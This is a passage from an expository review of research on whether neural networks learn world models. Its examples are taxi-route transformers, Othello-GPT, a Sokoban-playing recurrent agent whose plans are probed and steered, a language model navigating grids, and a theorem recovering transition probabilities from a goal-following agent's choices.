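The results also depend on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues tried several and concluded that no model recovers the map at any of them. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because it accepts almost anything. At one in ten thousand, it scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for distinction precision and 0.97 for distinction recall. These scores look considerably better than those in the table.

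### Streets that do not exist

To draw the map a model implies, the team had the model generate routes for 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps all the real intersections and uses real streets wherever it can, adding a street only when the model makes a turn for which there is none. It runs the new street to a nearby intersection, within half a mile in the main version, from which the rest of the route stays valid for as long as possible.

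The map from the random-walk model has streets labelled "northwest" that head east, and others that would need flyovers above the streets between their ends. For comparison, the team drew a map from correct routes with random wrong turns inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just random wrong turns on otherwise correct routes. The paper concludes that the models are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

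To test what this means in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one while it was generating a route, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. When 1% of turns were replaced with random legal ones, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when 10% of turns were replaced, and to zero at 50%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were. When three-quarters were instead replaced with the legal turn the model rated least likely, 51% of its routes were valid.

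A detour changes the taxi's position but not the streets, so a driver with a map could plan a new route from there. The shortest-path model was trained only on shortest routes, while the random-walk model was trained almost entirely on rides that strayed from them. The random-walk model's better result may therefore reflect the similarity between detours and its training rides as well as a better map.

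### The same tests on Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between training sets in two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random. Experts' preferences among moves cannot easily explain the compression score of 0.00, because the test compares pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

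The team also gave eight language models seating puzzles about three people in three seats. A prompt contains statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", and the state is the set of arrangements consistent with them. When the statements determined the whole arrangement, GPT-4 always answered correctly. In the compression test, the model reads two different sets of statements that allow the same arrangements and judges whether a further statement is possible. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best score, 53% according to the paper's table, although the paper's text states that no model exceeded 40%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better.

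### Losing one's place on a good map

A false street can appear in the reconstruction because the model's map is wrong, or because the map is correct but the model represents the taxi's location incorrectly. If its activations encode an intersection ten blocks from the taxi's actual position, the model may predict a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi is, and the reconstruction algorithm will draw a street for it.

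Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model to find out which had happened. They averaged the activations over visits to each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the current activations. This method was right more than 99% of the time on new rides. To test whether the model uses the encoded position, they edited it when the taxi was one turn from its destination, substituting another intersection that was also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would be correct from the substituted intersection, which it never did without the edit.

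The researchers also tested whether the model had learned which intersections the streets connect. They added the signal for one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 77% of 8,934 streets. This comes closer to showing a world model than the Othello edits did because, unlike them, it tests where a turn leads.

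Thousands of intersections share a small part of the model's activations, so their signals overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can become stronger than it. Such states, at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, make up only 0.1% of the states in rides like those used for training, but 5.4% in rides like those used to reconstruct the map. Of the latter rides that ended in an illegal turn, 57% did so in one of these states.

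A model can fail the compression test even when it recognises that two routes lead to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of such routes, and in every pair the activations encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When the team kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So the model went wrong somewhere in the long continuations.

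The reply shows that a tangled map in the output doesn't imply a tangled map inside the random-walk model, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%. Either something else also goes wrong, or strengthening the signal at one layer only partly corrects the model's representation of position.

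The model also uses different information to make legal turns than to reach the destination. It has a separate signal for the destination's compass direction. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the model reached the most distant destinations 23% of the time, down from 94%.

The original conclusion largely holds for the two shortest-path models. The same methods recovered the correct next intersection for 24% of turns in the shortest-path model and 12% in the noisy one, compared with 89% in the random-walk model. Even the current position could be read with only about 20% accuracy in both shortest-path models, far below the 91% and 92% that the 2024 paper reported for its linear probe. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the two teams fitted their readouts differently and Beckmann's used at most 100 examples per intersection.

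Other researchers have tried to improve the map by changing the training task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on random walks, the highest of the four training methods it compares. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size and found a smaller gain, from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several turns ahead also improves compression but slightly lowers distinction precision. A model that treats more routes alike may also merge some that it should keep apart.

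### What a model learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approach the question from another side. They train a model further on a small amount of new data and examine how it generalises. They call this an inductive-bias probe, an inductive bias being a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. (Unlike the probes discussed so far, it does not read activations.)

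To apply the method to the four-intersection town, the researchers would give each intersection a random label, 0 or 1. They would train the model on a few routes, each paired with the label of the intersection where it ends, then have it label other routes. They would repeat this with many random labellings. If the model generalises by intersection, it will give "east, north" and "north, east" the same label each time, because both end at C. It should often give routes to B and routes to C different labels. The researchers score these two tendencies separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model.

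On a line of five positions, where the only moves are left, right and stay, a transformer's top-rated move was always legal. Yet it scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. On Othello the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. An identical network without any training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had not made the network more inclined to generalise by board. (The Othello test used reorderings of a single ten-move opening, which is a small part of the game.)

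The models tended to mistakenly treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The team also trained Mamba, another kind of network, to write out the whole board. Mamba often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it to predict legal moves. A network can use information for the task it was trained on and still fail to use it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. A model can also group states by their legal moves and still have a map. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations. These groups appear early in training, and the model later learns to separate the intersections within them. When the model loses track of its location, the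 grouping makes illegal turns less likely, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the real one.

In the best-known experiment of their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's.

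Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace this failure to the design of the model. The original divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which positions are close together, and did so poorly. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. When the network received only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from its activations almost perfectly. When it received 100 positions, the probe recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. Kepler described orbits by such ellipses before Newton explained them with forces. The evidence comes from probes on simplified orbits, so it doesn't show that either network would pass the inductive-bias test.

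### When an incoherent map is good enough

Someone who only wants directions might say the false map doesn't matter, because the shortest-path model finds the shortest route 97% of the time. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) likewise treats success in the task a model is used for as the most robust test of a world model, though it notes that this test gives little information about why a model fails. Liu's planet results also support this view, because the network that fitted ellipses was less sensitive to noise and so predicted positions more accurately than the one that computed forces.

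The objection holds if the trips resemble those in training and the user needs only a good route. It also holds if a wrong proposal does little harm and something else checks each turn, such as a driver who can see that the street is closed. Such a user should ask whether the model ever proposes an impossible turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) addresses this question by searching for valid sequences after which a model makes an invalid move. A model is "sound" if no such sequence exists. This standard needs no probability threshold, because it considers only the move that the model outputs. The program that retraces its turns would be sound in the four-intersection town, even though it has no map.

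The objection fails once the user needs something that the training routes did not cover, such as rerouting after a closure, as the detour experiment shows. It also fails when the user wants the coherent structure itself, for example to map an unknown city from its traffic or to find a law of nature in a model's predictions. Judgements about what cannot be reached are a third case. A model can show that a destination is reachable by producing one valid route, even if it is wrong about most of the city, but to conclude correctly that no route exists, it has to be right about every street that might have provided one. An agent without a complete map may still be reliable about particular transitions, and researchers can certify those one at a time.

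## Reachable outcomes in an agent that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a single legal push can make a level unsolvable. To play well, an agent has to judge what a sequence of moves can still achieve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such judgements in a network that plays Sokoban. They were able to read and change the routes it planned to take.

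### Pushes that cannot be undone

The agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. When it steps onto a box's square, it pushes the box one square further in the same direction. It cannot pull boxes. The level ends in success once every target has a box on it.

To push a box right, the agent must stand to its left. If a box is in the top left corner of a room, the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it right or down, and walls block the box from moving left or up. The box can never move again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a long unbroken wall can slide along it but can't leave it, so it can only reach targets along that wall.

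Every push that leads to these positions is legal, so an agent as good at picking legal moves as Othello-GPT could still lose every level. Working out whether a level is solvable can also be very hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays fast on all levels as they grow.

### A network that learned by trial and error

Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and others introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next. This state has the same layout as the board, with each of the network's three layers holding 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Before every move, the network updates all three layers three times. The researchers call each round a tick.

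The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves. Researchers call it "model-free" because no part of it was trained specifically to predict the next board, so any world model it has must be implicit. Yet DRC agents behave as if they plan. They outperform MuZero, an agent that searches through a learned world model, and they solve more levels when made to wait a few steps before their first move.

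### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban would keep track of two things for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

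Each square is given one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent had finished a level. They recorded 3,000 levels to train linear probes and another 1,000 to test them. The smallest probes received only one layer's 32 numbers for the square whose label they were predicting.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without detecting any plan. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures false alarms and misses for each label, then averages the five results. A probe that always predicted "never" would score at most 0.2. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's summary of the work, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent's approach and above 0.86 for box pushes at every layer. Probes that received the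 board instead of the activations scored 0.2 and 0.25.

Activation probes that also read the neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the network seems to store each label at the square it concerns. When the researchers drew the labels as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time.

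In 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The labels read at later ticks predicted its eventual behaviour better. This shows the plan settling on what the agent will do, though the same would happen if the plan were bad. Waiting also helps the agent solve levels, and during training it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well. The agent also formed coherent plans in levels with six boxes, although it had never seen such levels in training, so it is unlikely to be recalling memorised routes.

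### A corridor that the box would block

Bush's summary describes one level in which the shortest route for a box goes rightward along a corridor and then up to a target. The encoded plan first follows this route, although the agent cannot carry it out. The simplified layout below contains the same problem. A is the agent, B is the box, T is the target, # is a wall and a dot is an open square.

```
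######
###..#
#....#
#..#T#
#AB..#
#..#.#
######
```

The short route for the box is right, right, up, but the second push makes the level unsolvable. It leaves the box at the end of the corridor, directly below the target. To push the box up, the agent must stand on the square below it, and the only way onto that square is through the square the box now occupies. The agent could walk round and push the box down from above, but this would only trap the box in the dead end.

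A longer route works, with five pushes instead of three. The agent walks round to stand below the box and pushes it up twice. It then goes to the box's left side and pushes it right twice, and finally goes above it and pushes it down onto the target. If a network corrected its plan in this layout, the "box push direction" of the box's starting square would change from right to up.

No wall blocks the box anywhere on the short route. To reject that route, an agent has to consider where it would need to stand for each push and whether it could get there. In the actual level, the encoded plan changed from the short route through the corridor to a longer one that the agent could complete. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluated the short route and found it infeasible.

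The arrows could also have changed because the network came to favour the longer route for some other reason, or because the probe's output was wrong for the early ticks. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how the network drops a route.

### Walls as negative values

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found such a mechanism in a separately trained DRC network. They directly examined its 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and identified 59 that store the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Learned weights copy high values to the next square in the channel's direction, so routes grow one square at a time. These weights encode where a push leads, and the team regards them as part of a learned transition model.

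Walls produce negative values in these channels. If a growing route hits a wall, the negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it, which allows another branch to grow. In a 20 × 20 level, the network abandoned a blocked route in this way and then found the correct one. When the team changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the blocked route did not fade, and the encoded plan went through the wall.

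They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening 85% of the time in channels that hold plans for the more distant future, and 49% of the time in channels for roughly the next ten moves. The team notes that negative values in these short-term channels have other uses, such as settling which of two routes to take.

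When the experimenters changed the signal, an impossible route remained. This is better evidence that the network encodes impossibility than an arrow disappearing. But it covers routes that run into walls, whereas the corridor route fails because the agent can't get behind the box, and the network may handle that differently.

### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans they had decoded control the agent's behaviour. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Both options were open in every level. Without interference, the agent takes the short one.

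The intervention adds a probe's direction for a label to the activations at a square. At every step, the researchers added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the direction for an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had made the move the arrow indicated. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

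| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so merely disturbing the short route can send the agent the other way. For boxes, this makes the result at the first layer fairly weak, but the gap at the third layer is too large for disturbance alone to explain. The researchers' examples also show the decoded plan switching to the long route, which suggests that the agent made a new plan and followed it.

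Probes may not be the best way to control the agent, however. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the move their network was about to make. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for earlier probes. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the probes. The team argues that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

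### Routes the agent could take but does not

If a probe decodes a route from the agent's activations, the agent is treating that route as possible, at least for the moment. The label "never" means only that the agent doesn't intend to use a square. There can be several reasons for this, so the label doesn't show that the agent treats using the square as impossible.

In the intervention levels, the agent does not plan to use the long route before the edit, although the route is open and the agent can complete it when steered. In the corridor level, the agent eventually drops a route because it can't complete it. The probe gives the unused squares the same label in both cases because its training labels record only where the agent went.

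An available route can also be missing from the network's plan because the network never finished encoding it. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels, which their network solved on grids up to 15 × 15 but not on larger ones. The signal for a route fades as the route gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 × 25. The original network's plan for the larger levels stopped before connecting the box to the target, so it would be misleading to say that the network judged those levels impossible.

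The activations can briefly contain more than one available route. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When they removed the weights responsible for this competition, both routes stayed active. An observer who reads the plan early may therefore see an alternative that is gone by the time the agent acts.

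The losing route need not be worse, either. The team started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network thus seems to favour the route that connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest.

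To find out which routes an agent judges available, researchers would need different labels. They could use a Sokoban solver to mark the squares from which a given box could be pushed to a target, then test whether a probe can recover these labels on routes the agent does not plan to take. An intervention could show whether the agent uses this information.

### Predicting the next five moves

In an earlier study, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well an agent's actions can be predicted from its internals, without first working out what those internals represent. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban: MuZero and Thinker, which plan by running simulations in a learned world model; a DRC agent; and IMPALA, a conventional network that shows no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a second network to predict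 the agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

The predictor was right 40% of the time when its input was only MuZero's current board and move, and 87% of the time when the input also included the simulated sequence of moves that MuZero had visited most often in its search. Perfect accuracy could not be expected, because MuZero searches again at every step and may then choose a different move. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the activations contained plans or because they described the board in a more convenient form. For DRC, later work by Bush and colleagues supports the first explanation.

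Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve the predictions at all. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents ignore the blue paint because it has no effect on the reward. But Bush and colleagues could predict from a DRC agent's activations whether it would step onto any given square. The results probably differ because Bush's probes were trained to predict a specific label at a specific square, while Chung's predictor also had to learn how the activations relate to the board. A failure to predict behaviour from an agent's activations may therefore be due to the method used to read them.

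Chung and colleagues predicted the behaviour of the DRC and IMPALA agents by running them inside a learned world model. When the model was accurate, these simulations predicted behaviour even better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans did. When it was poor, accuracy in predicting moves generally fell further than it did for the planning agents. One undersized model let the agent push a box through a wall, so the agent was responding to boards that the game could never produce.

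Agents like MuZero and Thinker also make it easier to distinguish the route an agent intends to take from the other routes available to it, because their searches leave a record of simulated moves, including moves they did not choose. A researcher can check whether an agent simulated an unused route and what result it predicted. In a DRC network, any comparison between routes happens in the activations, mostly within a few ticks.

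### A language model with a blurred map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's apparent mistakes make sense given its own picture of the world. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly before choosing each move. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open rooms to mazes.

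The team trained a nonlinear probe to recover the grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it recovered walls poorly. This is the most serious gap for judgements about possible moves, because walls determine where the agent can go and where it can push boxes.

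The researchers then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Taken alone, this suggests that more than half of the model's apparent mistakes were reasonable given its internal representation of the grid. The share ranged from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes.

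The other results make it doubtful that the model acts on the decoded map. If it did, its moves should fit that map better than the true grid, but across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true grid. The reported rates for 7 × 7 grids imply that for every 100 moves, about eight or nine were optimal only on the true grid and about one only on the decoded map. On 15 × 15 grids, there were about 13 of each.

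So when the two maps disagree, the model often acts on correct information that the probe missed. This is unsurprising because the grid is still in the model's input, and the model can read it again while reasoning. Some of its mistakes on large grids may well come from an imprecise representation of its own position and the goal's, but the study does not establish this for 57.9% of them.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that restricting the probe to output a single position each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But this test is lenient, because every additional position can add moves that count as optimal.

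The team also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, from activations before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% over the same reasoning. The activations therefore hold some information about a route, but much less than probing revealed in the Sokoban agent, and after reasoning that information mostly concerns the next step.

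The researchers also did not find a simple way to change the model's moves by editing its internal map of the grid. They copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, one layer at a time, and the chosen move did not change in any of 456 runs. Editing all layers at once changed the move only at the grid's own symbols or immediately before the answer, not at the positions where the probe had read the map before the reasoning. The decoded map therefore has weaker support than the Sokoban plans, since editing those plans did redirect the agent.

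Some of the model's mistakes also seem to have little to do with its map. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys in games are worth collecting. If so, it could take a detour even with a perfectly accurate map of the open routes.

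## Recovering judged probabilities from a goal-following agent's choices

Researchers read the Sokoban agents' plans from their activations, but a goal-conditioned agent, which takes its goal as an input, can reveal some of its judgements through its choices alone. The experimenter sets the goal and watches what the agent does. Richens and colleagues built a procedure that estimates transition probabilities using only an agent's first actions, and they proved a limit on its error. An agent may pass up an action because it judges success unlikely or because it values the outcome less. Their goals rule out the second explanation by offering two options worth exactly the same.

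### Goals that force a bet

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can see which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which matters a great deal for judgements about possibility. The agent is deterministic, so it always picks the same action given the same history and goal.

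The simplest goals name a set of acceptable states or actions and specify whether the agent must reach one now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

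The theorem assumes that, for every such goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible chance is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.45. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture, and it does not require the agent's preferences to be rational.

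To measure one transition probability, the experimenter gives the agent a composite goal that works like a bet. Take the delivery robot again, now holding a key at a door that locks itself whenever it closes. Let p be the chance that turning the key opens the door. The robot must do one of two things:

- beep first, and then open the door at most k times in n attempts
- flash a light first, and then open the door more than k times in n attempts.

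The robot's only choice is which side to take. Its first action commits it to that side, and it cannot change p. Winning on either side satisfies the same goal, so the only reason to prefer one side is that the robot is more likely to win there.

After each attempt, the robot has to get back to the locked door and turn the key again. It can always do so, because every state is reachable from every other, and there is no deadline, so taking the long way round costs nothing. The best possible chance of winning on each side therefore depends only on p. If X is the number of times the door opens, then

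P(X = r) = [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] · pʳ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

To prove this, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns the agent directly to the state where it makes its attempts. Adding an action cannot lower the best possible chance of success, and they show that an agent without this action can do as well.

### Where the agent changes sides

Suppose that p is 0.3 and n is 10. The experimenter starts with k = 0 and raises it by one each time.

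| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | flash |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | flash |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | flash |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | beep |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | beep |

An optimal agent switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3. Using the formula above, an observer who does not know p can infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.259 and 0.355. Richens and colleagues estimate p by dividing the switching point by n, which gives 0.3 here. Their algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.25. The difference between the two estimates shrinks as n grows.

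A slightly suboptimal agent may still have to switch at the same place. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance of winning at k = 2 must be at least 0.9 × 0.617 = 0.555. Beeping would give it only 0.383, so it has to flash. With δ = 0.4, the minimum falls to 0.370, so the agent can beep one step early.

### How large the error can be

Richens and colleagues write n for both the number of attempts and the goal depth. They are different numbers. Each attempt contains two subgoals (be at the door and turn the key, then get the specified result), and the opening signal adds one more, so n attempts make a goal of depth N = 2n + 1. Ten attempts have a depth of 21. Theorem 1 concerns an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth N, where N is greater than 1. Its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

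|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In terms of the number of attempts, n, the right-hand side is √[p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))]. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.153, a loose guarantee. With 1,000 attempts it is 0.015. When δ is small and n is large, a second version of the bound shrinks faster. It is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

The proof uses the agent's choices on either side of the switching point, k*. Together, these choices imply that "at most k*" and "at least k*" each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For an optimal agent this fraction is one half, so k* is a median of X, a value with at least half the probability on each side, counting the value itself. With a higher failure rate, k* can be further from the median. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, k* is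 within √[np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)] of the average number of openings, np.

An agent's choices can reveal p accurately even when its failure rate is very high. With δ = 0.9 and 1,000 attempts, the error bound for p = 0.3 is 0.046. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would therefore reveal p to within 0.05, provided that it maintained this standard down to depth 2,001. That condition is demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic agent that looks only at its current state and goal cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth.

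The theorem's competence assumption is also stronger than the proof requires. It covers all composite goals up to depth N, but the proof uses only about n of them for each transition.

### Telling "never" from "hardly ever"

The figures below show what can be learned from these bets about an action that the agent judges impossible. They are calculated from the set-up of Theorem 1 and do not appear in the paper.

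If the key can never open the door, an optimal agent beeps at every k, starting from zero. But it also beeps at every k if no openings in n attempts is more likely than at least one. This happens when (1 − p)ⁿ is greater than one half, or

p < 1 − 2^(−1/n)

For n = 10, the threshold is 0.067, so the robot makes the same ten-attempt bets with a key that works one time in twenty as with a key to another building. To distinguish an impossible opening from one with a chance of one in a thousand, the experimenter needs a goal with about 693 attempts, which has a depth of 1,387. A chance of one in a million requires about 693,000 attempts. A failure rate above zero makes the distinction slightly harder. With δ = 0.1, the agent may still treat a chance of one in a thousand like zero until there are 747 attempts.

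Richens and colleagues note that the error in a very small probability can be large relative to the probability itself, so an agent that has limited depth or sometimes fails need not have learned the rarest transitions. They also note that their procedure has a "sparsity bias", because it sets all sufficiently small probabilities to zero.

Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent's bets can prove that a transition is possible, but no finite number of them can prove that it is impossible. If p is zero, betting on "more than 0" cannot succeed, so no agent with a failure rate below 1 makes that bet. A single flash at k = 0 therefore shows that this key can open the door. A beep shows only that the key opens it rarely, if at all.

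A different kind of goal would avoid the problem. Suppose the robot can either beep and keep turning the key until the door opens, with no time limit, or flash and win a fair coin toss. If p is above zero, the door eventually opens with probability 1, so an optimal agent beeps even when p is one in a million, and flashes only when p is zero. Richens and colleagues deliberately define sequential goals so that a failed step ends the sequence, which excludes unlimited retries. This bet also can't show how large p is, and it suits only an agent with time to spare, because an outcome with a chance of one in a thousand takes a thousand attempts on average.

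### Steps the agent cannot take back

All these bets rely on repetition, so the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. In Sokoban, an agent that pushes a box into a corner cannot go back and repeat the push, and the delivery robot cannot try again if the key snaps in the lock. The theorem does not cover environments with such irreversible steps, so it gives no guarantee about many of the judgements the Sokoban agent has to make.

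A restart button would satisfy the assumption. From any position the agent could return to the start of the level, and from there reach every other position that the level allows. But a lost position would then cost the agent one press of the button, and it could win its bets without ever recognising that the position was lost. (The Sokoban agent is also unsuitable for a simpler reason, as it has one fixed goal and accepts no others.)

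The assumption also means that every state in the environments the theorem covers can be reached by some route, although single transitions can be impossible. An agent that judged a state unreachable would therefore always be wrong.

Someone who recovered all the transition probabilities could try to work out from them what is reachable, but small errors may matter a lot. Suppose the only way between two halves of a building is a door that opens one time in a hundred. With ten attempts per bet, the estimate for that door is zero, so the recovered map shows no way between the halves, even though the average error across the building could still be tiny.

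### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is useless at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that this is due to the agent's short horizon rather than a weakness of the proof. If an optimal agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any individual transition probability.

A short-sighted agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If turning the key opens the door with probability 0.6 and pushing opens it with probability 0.2, turning the key is the best action. It would still be the best action if the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.02. For the proof, Richens and colleagues imagine a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any set of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. At best, a short-sighted agent's choices rank its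 actions, but they do not show whether even the best one is likely to work. Similarly, the taxi models' legal next turns revealed little about their maps.

Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows only that a controller of a certain kind follows a deterministic rule, which could be to take the same action in every state. The theorem is widely taken to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. The theorems that Richens and colleagues prove connect a model to success at goals with several steps, which is more demanding than following such a rule.

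### A test in a small random world

Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The team trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The agents learned the environment's transition probabilities from these steps, then used what they had learned to plan. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

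The team used a simpler version of the algorithm, with bets that compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. Recovering the whole environment takes 2,000 series of bets, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An experimenter can shorten each series by halving the range of possible switching points with every bet instead of trying them in order. Even so, the method would be impractical in an environment with as many states as Sokoban.

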